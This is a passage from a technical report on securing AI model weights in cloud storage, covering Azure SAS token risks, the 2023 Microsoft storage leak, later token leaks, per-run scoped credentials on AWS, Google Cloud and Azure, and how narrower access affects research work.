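Unit 42's tests of deployed models used the default account, so they don't show how much a custom account would have helped. A company can also deploy its most valuable models from a separate Google project. In both studies of the serving account, the researchers copied models only from deployments in the same tenant project, so a malicious model in a different customer project should not be able to reach the valuable ones. Finer divisions are possible (see "How narrowly can a service identity be scoped?").

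Agents can also use individual identities, which Google now recommends. According to Google Cloud, agents don't share these identities by default, and no other account can impersonate them. The platform ties each access token to the agent's own certificate, so a stolen token doesn't work on another machine. This would have blocked the researchers' use of the service agent's token in *Double Agents*. Malicious code inside the agent can still read files itself, so the agent's permissions still have to be narrow.

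Google lists four services that support these identities, and the endpoints that serve ordinary models aren't among them. A company that uses those endpoints still has to choose between the default account and a custom one.

Companies can also make it harder for a malicious agent to send out what it reads. Google's VPC Service Controls, which set a boundary around a customer's projects, block a deployed agent's access to the public internet. Customers can also deploy agents from source files or container images instead of pickle files. Deploying from source files doesn't require a staging bucket, so an attacker has no staged pickle file to replace.

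## What happens when a storage token takes the place of an identity?

A shared-access token gives anyone who has it access to files, even someone without an account at the cloud provider. A company that has carefully limited its service identities' access can still leak a checkpoint through a link in an email, a notebook or a public code repository. In the best-documented case, researchers at Microsoft published a link to some image models in 2020. When an outside security company found the link in 2023, the link gave access to an entire storage account.

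### The Microsoft leak of 2023

Microsoft's AI research division had a public GitHub repository called robust-models-transfer, which offered code and models for image recognition. It included instructions for downloading the models from an Azure storage URL. The URL contained a shared access signature (SAS), Azure's form of the shared-access token.

Researchers at the security company Wiz found the repository while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the link covered the whole storage account, which held 38 terabytes of private files besides the models. That is as much data as 29 of Solar Open's checkpoints. The files included backups of two employees' workstations, which contained passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys, and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees.

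The link also gave full control of the files, so anyone who had it could delete or overwrite them. An attacker could have replaced the published models with malicious pickle files, which would have run the attacker's code on the machines of people who followed the repository's instructions.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 20, 2020 | The link first appears on GitHub, with an expiry date of October 5, 2021 |
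| October 6, 2021 | A new expiry date replaces the old one: October 6, 2051 |
| June 22, 2023 | Wiz finds the link and reports it to Microsoft |
| June 24, 2023 | Microsoft revokes the token |
| July 7, 2023 | A new token replaces the old one on GitHub |
| August 16, 2023 | Microsoft completes its internal investigation |
| September 18, 2023 | Both companies publish their accounts |

The change in October 2021 came one day after the first link expired. Most likely the downloads stopped working, and someone set a distant expiry date so that it wouldn't happen again. The renewed link stayed public for more than 20 months.

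Microsoft (2023) says it rescans the full history of public repositories belonging to the company and its affiliates. The scan had also detected this link, but the finding was recorded as a false positive. Microsoft says it has since fixed the cause.

### What the link put at risk

Microsoft described the exposed data as backups of two former employees' workstation profiles and those employees' Teams messages with colleagues. It said the leak exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. It also said neither Azure Storage nor the SAS feature had a vulnerability.

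Wiz's account sounds more serious than Microsoft's, but the two agree on most of the facts. Two people's conversations can easily include messages from 359 colleagues. The main difference is that Wiz lists passwords and secret keys, which Microsoft's statement leaves out. If any of them still worked in 2023, they would have put other services at risk. The former employees' passwords may have stopped working by then, but a secret key can belong to a system and keep working after the person who saved it leaves.

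It is also unclear whether anyone else used the link. TechTarget quotes Shir Tamari, one of the Wiz researchers, as saying "practically anyone" could have found and exploited it. Neither company reports that an outsider did. Azure keeps detailed records of requests made with a SAS only if the customer has turned on logging for that storage account. Microsoft doesn't say whether it had, so readers have to take its conclusion about the impact largely on trust.

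Neither account mentions unreleased models among the private files, and the image models were meant for the public. The leak therefore shows how such a link can fail, but it is not a known theft of secret weights. A company that keeps checkpoints in the same storage account as its public models could lose all of them through the same mistake.

### How a user creates an account SAS

The link was an account SAS, the broadest of Azure's three kinds of SAS. It depends on an account key, a long secret number that gives full access to the data in a storage account. Each storage account has two of these keys. Creating and using an account SAS usually works as follows.

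1. A user opens the storage account in Azure's web portal and chooses which files the token will cover, what its holder may do with them, and when it will expire.
2. The user's browser downloads the account key from Azure.
3. The browser writes the choices as a short text and calculates a signature from that text and the key.
4. The browser attaches the text and the signature to the storage address, which gives the user a link to share.
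5. When someone opens the link, the storage service repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If the signatures match and the token hasn't expired, the service allows the request.

Microsoft's *Create an account SAS* lists what goes into the calculation, which uses a standard method called HMAC-SHA256:

signature = HMAC-SHA256(account key; account name, permissions, services, resource types, start, expiry, IP addresses, protocol, version)

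A person with a read-only link can't change it to allow writing, because any change to the link's text requires a new signature, and making one requires the key. But the text has no field for a person's name. A valid signature proves only that someone with the key created the token, not who that person was or who is using the link now.

Users sign the token on their own machines. As Wiz points out, Azure therefore doesn't log the signing, and administrators can't look up the finished token in Azure. Azure's management interface can also issue an account SAS on request, as Microsoft's *Storage Accounts* shows, but someone who already has the key can create one without making a request.

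An administrator can revoke an account SAS only by changing the account key that signed it, which breaks every other account SAS and service SAS signed with that key. According to Microsoft's *Manage storage account access keys*, programs that use the key directly also lose access until someone updates them.

Changing the key can interrupt a lot of work on a machine-learning platform. Microsoft's *Regenerate storage account access keys* explains that Azure Machine Learning may use one storage account for both trained models and data, and that administrators have to update the platform after a key change. If the 40 projects in the worked example relied on the same key, replacing it after one leaked link could interrupt all of them.

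The second key makes planned changes easier, because a company can move its programs to it before changing the first key. After a leak, the company may not have time to do this, since the leaked link keeps working until the first key is changed.

### Account, service and user delegation SAS

| Kind | Key that signs it | Broadest scope | Longest life | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account SAS | Account key | Every file in the storage account, across several storage services | No limit by default | Change the account key |
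| Service SAS | Account key | Resources in one storage service, such as a bucket | No limit by default | Change the stored access policy, if the token has one; otherwise change the account key |
| User delegation SAS | Temporary key tied to an identity in Microsoft Entra ID | One bucket | Seven days | Revoke the temporary key, or remove the signer's role |

A stored access policy is a set of limits that Azure stores on its servers and applies to a group of links. An administrator can use it to make those links expire sooner, reduce their permissions or revoke them, according to Microsoft's *Define a stored access policy*. Microsoft could have used one to cancel the GitHub link without changing the key, but only if the researchers had used a service SAS and attached a policy to it, because the policy is optional for a service SAS and an account SAS doesn't support it.

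A user delegation SAS has stronger limits. According to Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS*, the holder can do only what the token and the signer's role both allow:

holder's permissions = token's permissions ∩ signer's permissions

The symbol ∩ means the permissions that appear in both sets. A researcher who can read only one project's bucket therefore can't create a link that opens another's. The signed text also includes the signer's ID, so an investigator can trace who created the link. If a program creates links for other people, it can add a reference number that connects its own records to the storage log, so the company can find out which user received each link.

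Microsoft introduced user delegation SAS tokens partly for services that sign links to stored files. Microsoft's *Announcing user delegation SAS tokens preview for Azure Storage blobs* notes that a service that signed links with the account key had full control of the whole account, even if it only needed to read some of the files. If an experiment tracker uses user delegation tokens for its download links instead, an attacker who takes over the tracker gets only the tracker's own permissions.

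But the person or program that uses the link still doesn't need an identity. A service identity can sign a user delegation SAS, and Azure's standard role for reading files includes the necessary permission if an administrator assigns it for the whole storage account. A thief who controls a training job with this role for a few minutes could sign a link that works on other machines for seven days, even after the job has ended and its access token has expired. The company can cancel the link by revoking the temporary key, but Microsoft warns that this may take effect late because Azure Storage caches keys and role assignments.

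### Why the token is missing from a map of permissions

The count of effective readers given earlier starts with the people and service identities that have permissions. A link adds readers who have neither permissions nor an act-as route. Let L be the set of people who have obtained a working link to the checkpoints. The formula then becomes:

Effective readers = |D ∪ all A(s) ∪ L|

A company can work out D and A(s) from its policies, with effort, but it has no similar record for L. In the worked example, suppose that someone puts an account SAS for the checkpoint storage in a public repository. Anyone who found the repository could download the checkpoints of all 40 projects, but a review of permissions would still list the same 210 people. The storage account would also look private, as Microsoft's did, because anonymous public access would be off.

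A link becomes visible only when someone uses it. Azure's storage logs then record how the request was authorized, along with details such as the token's permissions, but these logs can be expensive for busy accounts.

According to Microsoft's *Prevent Shared Key authorization for an Azure Storage account*, Azure's logs label requests from all three kinds of token as "SAS". An investigator can't tell from that label alone whether a request came from a one-hour link for a single file or a 30-year link for the whole account.

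A cheaper first check is to look at Azure's counts of requests by type of authorization, which Azure keeps for up to 93 days by default, according to Wiz. If all of a company's programs reach the checkpoints under service identities, the number of SAS requests should be zero. If it isn't, the company has a reason to turn on detailed logs and find the source.

Attackers also benefit from the missing record. Wiz cites a Microsoft report that intruders create powerful SAS tokens to get back into storage accounts they have broken into. After a break-in that could have exposed an account key, a company should change the key even if it finds no suspicious token, because the intruder might otherwise still have a working link after losing all other access.

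### Permission to list account keys

Some Azure roles let their holders manage a storage account but don't include permission to read its files. Many of these roles do include a permission called listkeys, which lets holders retrieve the account keys. A key gives access to every file, so holders of listkeys can in effect read the whole account. Owner and Contributor, two of Azure's most general roles, both include listkeys.

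For example, a company might give its orchestrator the Contributor role so that it can create storage for new projects. That role also lets the orchestrator request the account key and read all the checkpoints, so everyone who can act through the orchestrator counts as an effective reader. Reviewers who looked only for permission to read files would miss this access.

Criminals have used this permission in an attack. Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes an intrusion at a large company with many subsidiaries. The attackers found an account belonging to software, with the highest administrator role and no second login factor. They reset its password and used the account to make themselves owners of all the company's Azure subscriptions they could reach.

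The attackers then mapped the company's storage and opened private storage accounts to the internet. They listed the account keys, copied the data to their own systems, deleted much of the original, and demanded a ransom. Microsoft doesn't mention model weights among the data, but the same steps would have given the attackers access to a checkpoint stored in one of those accounts.

Azure Machine Learning provides another, less obvious way to obtain storage keys. By default, its workspaces use an account key to access their main storage account, according to Microsoft's instructions for changing this setting. If a team connects other storage with a key or a SAS, the platform saves that credential in a vault. Other workspace users with sufficient permission can retrieve it, according to Microsoft's *Authentication between Azure Machine Learning and other Azure services*.

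Training machines also use their own managed identity to get these credentials from the vault. Microsoft describes this as the way a compute cluster connects to storage. A training job's identity can therefore obtain the key to a storage account even if it has no role on that account. An administrator who wants to know what the job can read has to check its access to both the vault and storage.

A company can switch a workspace to identity-based access, in which each request uses a managed identity or the user's own login. For this setup, Microsoft instructs administrators to give data scientists a role on the storage account. If the role covers the whole account, each data scientist can still read every project's files there. But requests are tied to an identity, and an administrator can remove one person's access without affecting anyone else.

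After the switch, notebook machines can't connect to storage with the identity that Azure automatically creates for them, so an administrator has to set up a separate one. Jobs that take a model as input or produce one also need a separately created identity with a storage role. Microsoft doesn't support packaging models in this mode and lists known problems with it.

### Token leaks in 2025 and 2026

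Tokens for other services can expose weights in the same way. In late 2025, Wiz's *Exposure Report* examined the private AI companies on the Forbes AI 50 list, except a few that weren't on GitHub, and found that 65 percent had leaked at least one working password, key or token there. One unnamed company had leaked a Hugging Face token that gave access to about 1,000 private models. Its employees' Weights & Biases keys also exposed the training data of many private models.

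This exposed model weights more directly than the Microsoft leak did. Wiz doesn't report that anyone stole the models or say how valuable they were, and a thousand private models could include many small experiments. The 65 percent figure covers secrets of every kind, so it isn't the share of companies that exposed weights. Wiz also sells software that finds leaked secrets.

The Hugging Face token was in a fork, or copy of a repository, that its owner had deleted. Wiz had searched deleted forks, old versions of files and employees' personal repositories, which ordinary scans often miss. One company had a leak even though it had no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub. Almost half of Wiz's warnings to companies failed to reach them or got no reply.

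Leaked Hugging Face tokens were already common two years earlier. SecurityWeek reported that in November 2023 the security company Lasso found 1,681 valid tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organizations. 655 of them let the holder change files as well as download them.

Some leaked keys let people use a model but not copy it. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI left a key on GitHub that could have let anyone send questions to the company's private models for two months. Some of these models appeared to be built for internal data from SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. The leak could have revealed confidential information, but the reported access didn't include the models' weights.

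Cloud providers and model hubs can also lose credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an intruder took cloud and cluster credentials from the company's systems in July 2026. The company advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution and was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528*, published in 2025, describes Microsoft SAS tokens besides the 2023 link that also had excessive permissions, including write access to software releases. Microsoft responded by telling researchers that they can report a suspicious token without testing it, and that using one to open other people's data breaks the rules of its reward program. This protects the data, but outsiders will less often be able to publish an inventory like Wiz's, so the public may have to rely on the affected company's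 account of what a leak exposed.

### Azure's present controls

Administrators can now set a maximum lifetime for a SAS. Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures* describes a setting that compares the time between a token's start and expiry dates with this limit. The setting covers all three kinds of SAS. In its default mode, Log, it only records tokens that exceed the limit, and only if logging is turned on. In Block mode, it rejects them.

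In the default mode, a link valid until 2051 would still work. Block mode would stop it, but does not apply to a service SAS with a stored access policy or to a user delegation SAS used through an interface for Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets. A company may also have to change its account keys once before it can turn on the policy.

Even a short time limit leaves time to copy a model. Microsoft recommends that a SAS last for an hour or less. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could download 450 gigabytes in an hour. That is about a third of one Solar Open checkpoint, but more than twice the model's weights alone, which take up about 204 gigabytes at two bytes per number. A short lifetime protects best against someone who finds an old link. Limiting each token to a few files reduces the loss further (see "How narrowly can a service identity be scoped?").

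Turning off account keys is a stronger control. Azure then rejects every request made with an account key, an account SAS or a service SAS, including links created years earlier. User delegation links continue to work. The listkeys permission also becomes useless for reading files.

Azure allows account keys by default, but Microsoft recommends turning them off. Some Azure services stop working without the keys. For example, people who use Azure's browser-based command line lose access to the files it saves in that storage account. Microsoft advises companies to use the logs to find programs that rely on keys, and to move those programs to Entra ID before turning the keys off.

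A person or program that can manage the storage account can also turn its keys back on. The Contributor role allows this, so an orchestrator with that role could turn on the keys and then list them. To prevent this, a company can use Azure Policy, which enforces settings across many accounts. Microsoft's *Disable Shared Key authorization and enforce with Azure Policy* recommends starting in a mode that only reports accounts that allow keys. The company can later switch to Deny, which stops users from turning keys on.

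This would have been less effective against the attackers in the 2025 intrusion because, as owners of the subscriptions, they could assign themselves roles, including one that allows reading files directly. But a new role assignment appears in a permissions review, unlike a copied key or a signed link.

Microsoft supplies GitHub's secret scanner with a test for SAS tokens in leaked links. The test used to flag links to sensitive content, such as disk images and private keys. After the 2023 leak, Microsoft extended it to any SAS token whose lifetime or permissions may be excessive. The scanner checks public code, so it won't find a link in an email or a private notebook. Somebody also has to judge its warnings correctly, which didn't happen with Microsoft's own scan.

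The Microsoft researchers wanted to keep models available to the public for years, so expiring links were a poor fit. Wiz recommends a separate storage account for files shared outside the company. With a read-only link to such an account, the researchers could have chosen any expiry date, and the workstation backups would have stayed private.

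## How narrowly can a service identity be scoped?

A training job can run with permission to read two folders and write to one of them. AWS, Google Cloud and Azure can all enforce limits close to this and issue credentials that cover only a single run. These limits protect the weights only if the job can't get a broader identity from the machine it runs on.

### The permissions of one training job

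Suppose a job in project 17 of the worked example will train a new model from an existing checkpoint. An administrator can build the job's permissions in five steps.

1. Create a service identity for project 17, with no access to other projects.
2. Let the job read the folder with the starting checkpoint and the folder where the run saves its own checkpoints. It needs the second folder to resume after a failure.
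3. Let it write only to the run's own folder, so that it can't replace the starting checkpoint with a malicious file.
4. Let it list file names only in those two folders.
5. Give it no permission to change the bucket's policy, because it could use that to grant itself everything else.

AWS's sample policies need some changes to match this list. AWS offers a version for training jobs that grants access to particular files and folders instead of every bucket. But it allows both reading and writing in all of them, including the input folder, and lets the job list the whole bucket. An administrator can fix this by putting read and write permissions in separate rules and limiting listing to the two folders.

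The administrator also has to check the bucket's policy. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that within one account, AWS combines the permissions in the role's policy and the bucket's policy. If an old bucket policy lets project 17's role read everything, narrowing the role's policy won't remove that access. A deny rule in either policy will remove it, because a deny rule overrides any permission.

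The available figures on how much separate policies help come from small cloud applications, not training platforms. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) compared the code of 789 open-source AWS applications with the permissions their developers had granted. On average, an application had 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55. An application's overprivilege ratio, a measure of excess permissions, was 95.94 when all its functions shared one policy and 3.60 when each function had its own.

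More than half of the applications had no excess permissions, so the high average comes from the rest, especially those that used asterisks. The two ratios may overstate the benefit of splitting a policy, because developers who write separate policies may also be more careful in general.

### Narrowing each run on AWS

Each new run has a new folder, so an administrator would have to edit the role before every run to keep to the five steps. It is easier to let the role cover all of project 17's folders, but then every run can read every checkpoint in the project.

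A session policy avoids this choice. It is a list of permissions that a program supplies when it takes on a role. According to AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, the resulting credentials allow only what the role and the list both allow:

session's permissions = role's permissions ∩ session policy

For run 412 of project 17, the session policy could look like this:

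```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": [
        "arn:aws:s3:::example-models/p17/base/step-9000/*",
        "arn:aws:s3:::example-models/p17/run-412/*"
      ]
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:PutObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-models/p17/run-412/*"
    },
    {
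      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-models",
      "Condition": {
        "StringLike": {
          "s3:prefix": ["p17/base/step-9000/*", "p17/run-412/*"]
        }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The first rule covers reading, the second writing, and the third listing. This run can't delete files, even if the project's role allows it, because the rules don't include deletion. If someone added a folder from project 18 to the rules by mistake, the run still couldn't read it, because the role doesn't cover project 18.

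The job shouldn't be able to take on the role itself, because it could then omit the session policy and get everything the role allows. Instead, a company can set up a broker, a small program that researchers can't change. When a run starts, the broker takes on the project's role with that run's list and gives the job the resulting credentials.

Clever (2019), an education software company, used session policies in a similar way to limit what its own code could reach. It worried that a coding error might mix up data from different customers, but it had thousands of customers, and a separate AWS account for each would have been hard to manage. Clever wanted to contain mistakes, but the same limit applies to an attacker who takes over the code.

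AWS limits a session policy to 2,048 characters. The example uses fewer than 500 without spaces, and each additional checkpoint would add about 75, so there is room for roughly 20 more, too few to cover all 40 projects. For longer lists, the broker can refer by name to as many as 10 policies the company has saved in advance.

The credentials last between 15 minutes and 12 hours. If the broker itself runs under a role, the maximum is one hour, because AWS applies that limit when one role assumes another. A 55-day run like Solar Open's would then need new credentials more than 1,300 times. If the broker failed for more than an hour, the job might be unable to save its next checkpoint.

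A SageMaker training job takes a role, and the person who starts it can't attach a session policy. A company could create a new role for each run instead. AWS allows 1,000 roles per account by default, and it raised the maximum from 5,000 to 10,000 in May 2026 (AWS, 2026). If a company created roles at the rate of ByteDance's evaluations, about 109 a day, it would reach 10,000 in three months unless it deleted old ones.

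A broker can also limit when a job may read. If a run starts 21 times in 55 days, and the broker allows reading for an hour at each start and only writing after that, the job can read checkpoints for 21 of 1,320 hours, or less than 2 percent of the time. Loading a checkpoint on the Solar Open cluster took 33 minutes on average, so an hour would usually be enough. A thief who controlled the running job could still copy the current weights from its memory, but could download older checkpoints from the bucket only during those 21 hours.

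### Narrowing each run on Google Cloud and Azure

Google's equivalent is the credential access boundary. According to Google Cloud's *Credential Access Boundaries overview*, a program gets an ordinary access token for a service account, then exchanges it for one that allows only listed kinds of action on listed buckets. A condition can also limit the token to files whose names start with a given folder path.

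A boundary can have up to 10 rules, each for one bucket, and a token can have only one boundary. Google also warns that a condition that checks only file names lets a job read its checkpoints but not list them, because a request to list files refers to the bucket rather than to any file in it. The correct fix is to add a second check on the folder that the job asks to list, but an administrator who sees the error might remove the condition altogether.

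According to Google Cloud's *Create a downscoped short-lived credential*, boundaries work only for Cloud Storage, and a token with a boundary gives no access to anything outside that boundary. A job that also uses other Google services therefore needs a second identity for them. Google suggests using a broker on a private network to hand out the narrowed tokens. If the company starts many different runs, the broker can create the tokens itself with a Google software library, which reduces requests to Google's token service.

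On Azure, a broker can sign a user delegation SAS token for each run. Microsoft supports limiting the token to a folder only if the storage account has a hierarchical namespace, which organizes files into real folders. Otherwise, a token covers either one file or the whole bucket. A large checkpoint often has many files, so the company would then need many tokens or a separate bucket for each run.

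Each token has one location and one set of permissions. A job therefore needs one token to read its starting checkpoint and another to read and write in its own folder.

The broker needs permission to request the signing key for the whole storage account, but it doesn't need access to all the files. An administrator can give it the Storage Blob Delegator role on the account, which covers only the key, and a read and write role on one bucket. The broker can then sign links only to that bucket.

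Microsoft also lets the signer restrict a token to certain IP addresses. This could stop a stolen token from working outside the training cluster, but requests using the restricted token fail if the cluster is in the same Azure region as the storage. Microsoft recommends network rules for that case. An administrator can also add conditions to an Azure role assignment, for example on a file's path. Conditions suit a project's permanent folder better than a single run's folder, because someone has to change the assignment whenever the path changes.

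### The encryption key as a second gate

If a company encrypts its checkpoints on AWS with a key that it manages, a program needs two permissions to read them, one for the file and one to decrypt with the key:

identities that can read = identities with storage permission ∩ identities with decryption permission

A company can use this to separate its most valuable models from the rest. In the worked example, each project has about 10 people besides the administrators. If the evaluation harness can read every project's files, and none of the 10 people on one valuable project uses it, then 76 people can copy that project's weights: the 10 project members, the harness's 60 users and the six administrators.

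If the company encrypts the project's checkpoints with a separate key and doesn't let the harness use it, the number of people who can copy them falls to 16. The harness can still test the model through an inference server that has the key. If the administrators can't decrypt the checkpoints either, only the 10 people on the project can copy them.

That last step works only if the people who manage the bucket can't also change the rules for the key. Google Cloud advises keeping the two kinds of administrator separate.

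One encryption key per model tier is easier to manage than one per run, but it doesn't replace folder limits. Projects in the same tier share a key, so only their storage permissions keep them apart. AWS's sample decryption rule doesn't specify a key, so an administrator has to add the right one. If the broker uses session policies, the run's list also has to include the key, or the job can't read its own files.

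The second gate works differently on Google Cloud, where the storage service's own service agent decrypts the files. A program with storage permission doesn't need permission for the key, so using separate keys doesn't limit which programs can read which files. In an emergency, though, the company can disable a key to make every file encrypted with it unreadable for everyone. A company that wants two gates on Google Cloud can have the training program encrypt each checkpoint before uploading it. A key service can also check what software is requesting a key before releasing it (see "Can a workload use weights without being able to copy them?").

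### Limiting who can take on the identity

A narrow identity for project 17 helps little if people on other projects can use it. AWS's tighter sample policy for notebooks limits storage access to named files, but still lets the notebook pass any role in the account to SageMaker. An AWS-managed policy allows only roles with certain words in their names, such as "SageMaker". If all 40 projects put that word in their roles' names, the rule doesn't separate them. Listing the exact role that each project's members may pass is safer.

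A company can also stop people from choosing roles at all by having researchers fill in a fixed job template with the project, code version and settings. The orchestrator checks that the researcher belongs to the project, then selects the role and output folder. The researcher's code can still copy whatever that role can read, so the template protects the other 39 projects better than the researcher's own. For routine evaluations, the template can also specify the code, which prevents this copying by anyone who can't edit that code.

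Netflix similarly labeled its roles so that each worked only with certain applications, and it added per-application controls to its deployment tool. Netflix says the two measures together stopped people from gaining permissions by deploying code under another application's role.

A container with narrow credentials could still get the machine's broader access token from the metadata service. Administrators should therefore block that service for containers that don't need it, such as those that run scoring scripts or code written by a model. If the machine itself needs no storage access, they can also give its identity none, so that the token can't be used to read checkpoints even if someone later forgets the block.

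Netflix went further and made a machine's credentials work only on that machine. A thief who copied them would have to keep control of the machine to use them, which makes the theft easier to detect.

### Removing permissions that nobody uses

Most companies already have roles that are too broad, and rewriting them all by hand would take a long time. Cloud providers therefore offer tools that compare each identity's permissions with its recent activity and suggest which to remove. Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* describes a tool that uses the last 90 days of activity. The AWS tool described in *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub* also uses 90 days, and customers can't change that period.

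Suppose a company tests its disaster recovery every January and July with a job that reads the backup checkpoints. Ninety days after each test, the tool marks the job's role as unused, and the role stays marked for about three months until the next test. If the company removes unused permissions automatically, the job will fail in July, or earlier if there is a real disaster.

Google Cloud acknowledges that 90 days of usage history can miss tasks that run rarely, and uses machine learning to predict which unused permissions an identity will still need. A company shouldn't rely on such a prediction for a recovery job. It can exclude the role from trimming, or run the job every month, which keeps the permission in use and shows that recovery works. AWS also has a separate analyzer that lets the customer choose how much usage history to consider.

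That analyzer only examines identities that existed for the whole period. With a 90-day period, it would never check a role that a company created for a two-week run, so the company has to delete such roles when their runs end.

A more serious weakness for model weights is that these tools mostly remove actions from a policy without narrowing the locations it covers. According to AWS, the policies its analyzer recommends keep the locations from the existing policy. If a training role can read every bucket but only ever reads one folder, the recommended policy still lets it read every bucket, because the role does use its read permission.

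Google's tool can do somewhat better when administrators have granted access bucket by bucket. Google Cloud's *Review and apply role recommendations for Cloud Storage buckets* gives an example where the tool recommends withdrawing read access to a bucket after 90 days without use. But the tool can't help if all 40 projects share that bucket. To find unused access to folders, a company has to compare its policies with detailed logs of file reads.

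The tools can also count a permission as used when no job needed it. On Google Cloud, testing whether an identity has certain permissions counts as using all of them. A security scanner that runs this test every week could make an unnecessary permission look essential.

### What companies report about trimming

The largest published figure comes from Veolia, a French resource management company, which said it had removed 1.2 million permissions from more than 1,000 accounts used by people and software (quoted in Yadav and Zhang of Google, *Achieve least privilege with less effort using IAM Recommender*, 2020). That is an average of up to about 1,200 permissions per account, but the total is a poor measure of risk. One broad role can contain thousands of permissions, so replacing a single role on each account could produce a total this large. This was a one-time cleanup, and Veolia doesn't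 say how many programs stopped working.

Uber used the same tool every day to remove Google's broad Editor role. A program decided which removals could happen automatically and which a person had to check. Yadav and Zhang give no totals for Uber, and both examples come from a company promoting its own product. Their advice to look first at accounts with the iam.serviceAccounts.actAs permission is still useful here.

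In *Interview with Travis McPeak* (Farrow, 2018), a Netflix security engineer describes Repokid, the company's tool for trimming AWS roles. Netflix's deployment tool gives each new application its own role with a standard set of permissions, and Repokid later removes the ones the application hasn't used. An abandoned application eventually loses all its permissions, so its old code is less useful to an attacker.

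McPeak says the method fails for applications that use a permission only occasionally. Netflix excluded these relatively few applications from trimming and reviewed them by hand. If Repokid broke an application, the team could restore its earlier permissions by pressing a button. McPeak gives no figures for permissions removed or applications broken. Netflix's *Repokid* describes a tool that removes access to whole AWS services, so it would not have narrowed a role that reads only one bucket but has permission to read all of them.

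Yelp's *TTL as a Service* (2018), which covers employees' access rather than service identities, found that staff were more willing to let the company remove a permission after 90 days when they could get it back within a couple of hours. A training job that stops at night can't wait that long, so a company needs an automatic way to restore the job's permissions (see "What breaks in research when access is narrowed?").

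None of these accounts reports a failure rate, so there is no good estimate of how often automatic trimming breaks a job. A company can limit the damage by trying it first on notebooks, where a researcher will notice a missing permission immediately, and leaving recovery and training roles until last.

### Identities that the provider manages

Customers can't edit the standard roles that Google defines for its service agents. In most of the cases covered earlier, they can narrow access only by replacing the agent with a custom account or an individual identity.

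Google doesn't let a company fully replace the service identity in some cases, such as when a deployed model runs on a stored batch of data. The company's only option then is to keep unrelated checkpoints in a different Google project.

A provider can also widen such an identity's permissions without asking the customer. In December 2021, according to Yeboah-Duako and Datta, AWS accidentally changed the policy for its support service's role to let it read stored files. AWS had meant the role to read only the files' metadata. To read checkpoints encrypted with a customer's own key, the role would also have needed access to that key.

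### The least read access for each component

Deployment needs the least access. According to AWS's *How do I resolve Amazon S3 AccessDenied errors in SageMaker AI*, creating a deployable model requires only permission to read files, whereas a training job also has to list and write them. A pipeline doesn't need to open every candidate checkpoint, because it can choose the best one from the scores the harness has already recorded.

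| Component | Least read access to weights | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook | None for work with a model's answers; otherwise, the checkpoints its researcher is studying | An inference server, or a separate role for each project that can't pass other projects' roles |
| Orchestrator | None; each job it starts reads its starting checkpoint and its own run's folder | A separate identity for jobs, and a broker or a new role for each run |
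| Experiment tracker | None | References to checkpoints instead of stored copies |
| Evaluation harness | None for most tests; otherwise, only the checkpoint under test | An inference server, or credentials limited to that checkpoint |
| Deployment pipeline | The one checkpoint chosen for release | Recorded scores, and the exact path of the chosen file |

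## What breaks in research when access is narrowed?

Narrow permissions mostly interfere with tasks that cross a boundary, such as using another project's checkpoint or working at night. Granting access automatically can allow most of these tasks. Studying a model's internal activations is harder to accommodate, because popular software for this work has full access to the weights. It isn't known how much narrow access slows AI research overall, since the available studies of denied requests and workarounds come from other kinds of organizations.

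### Restarts and night-time debugging

A job that restarts after a crash can't open its last checkpoint if the company treats every start as a new run with its own folder. If a person has to approve each read, the job has to wait for approval.

Suppose a cluster of 480 GPUs, the size of Solar Open's, restarts 20 times in 55 days and waits an average of four hours for approval each time. The GPUs would be idle for 80 of 1,320 hours, or 6 percent of the run, a loss of 38,400 GPU-hours.

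The company can avoid this by approving the run once, at the start. The broker that hands out credentials then renews them automatically while the orchestrator lists the run as unfinished. This adds little risk because the job produced the checkpoints itself.

Debugging is less predictable. An engineer called at 3 a.m. because a run's error rate has jumped may want to compare several earlier checkpoints. At SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, RAND would give nobody persistent access and would have security staff review every sensitive action first. RAND acknowledges that this review may cause a significant delay.

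It is faster to grant access automatically within the team. The engineer on call gets read access to that one run for a few hours, and the system alerts a colleague. A second person on call has to approve access to anything outside the run. *Access Service* describes a similar tool at Segment, a software company, where colleagues approve temporary access to cloud accounts. Segment reasoned that a central team knows little about each request and might accidentally grant too much access.

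An attacker who has taken over the engineer's account could use the same grant, so the grant should cover only one run, and the alert should go to someone who is awake. The automatic grant also wouldn't meet RAND's rule on reviews, so a laboratory aiming for SL3 would need security staff who can review requests at night. RAND already expects a security team to be on call around the clock at SL2.

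### Branching from and comparing checkpoints

Researchers often start an experiment from a checkpoint that a colleague trained. If each run's credentials cover only its own folders, the new run can't read that checkpoint, even when both people work on the same project. The researcher may also be unable to find the checkpoint, because the run can't list files in the colleague's folder.

A catalogue can solve both problems. It shows each checkpoint's name, owner, training settings and scores, but not the weights. The researcher picks a checkpoint, and the broker adds it to the new run's permissions. This can happen automatically within a project. If the checkpoint belongs to another project, its owner approves the request, and the catalogue lets the requesting project's role read that checkpoint until the run ends.

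In the worked example, about 10 people besides the administrators can act through each project's roles, so a grant to another project adds at most about 10 person-project pairs. Thirty such grants at once would add about 300 pairs to the 648, and each new pair would cover only one checkpoint.

Comparing many checkpoints is harder when access is granted one checkpoint at a time. To find out when a model acquired an ability, a researcher might test hundreds of checkpoints from one run, which would require hundreds of requests. An inference server avoids this problem for tests that need only the model's answers. For other tests, the company can grant read access to the run's whole folder until the comparison ends.

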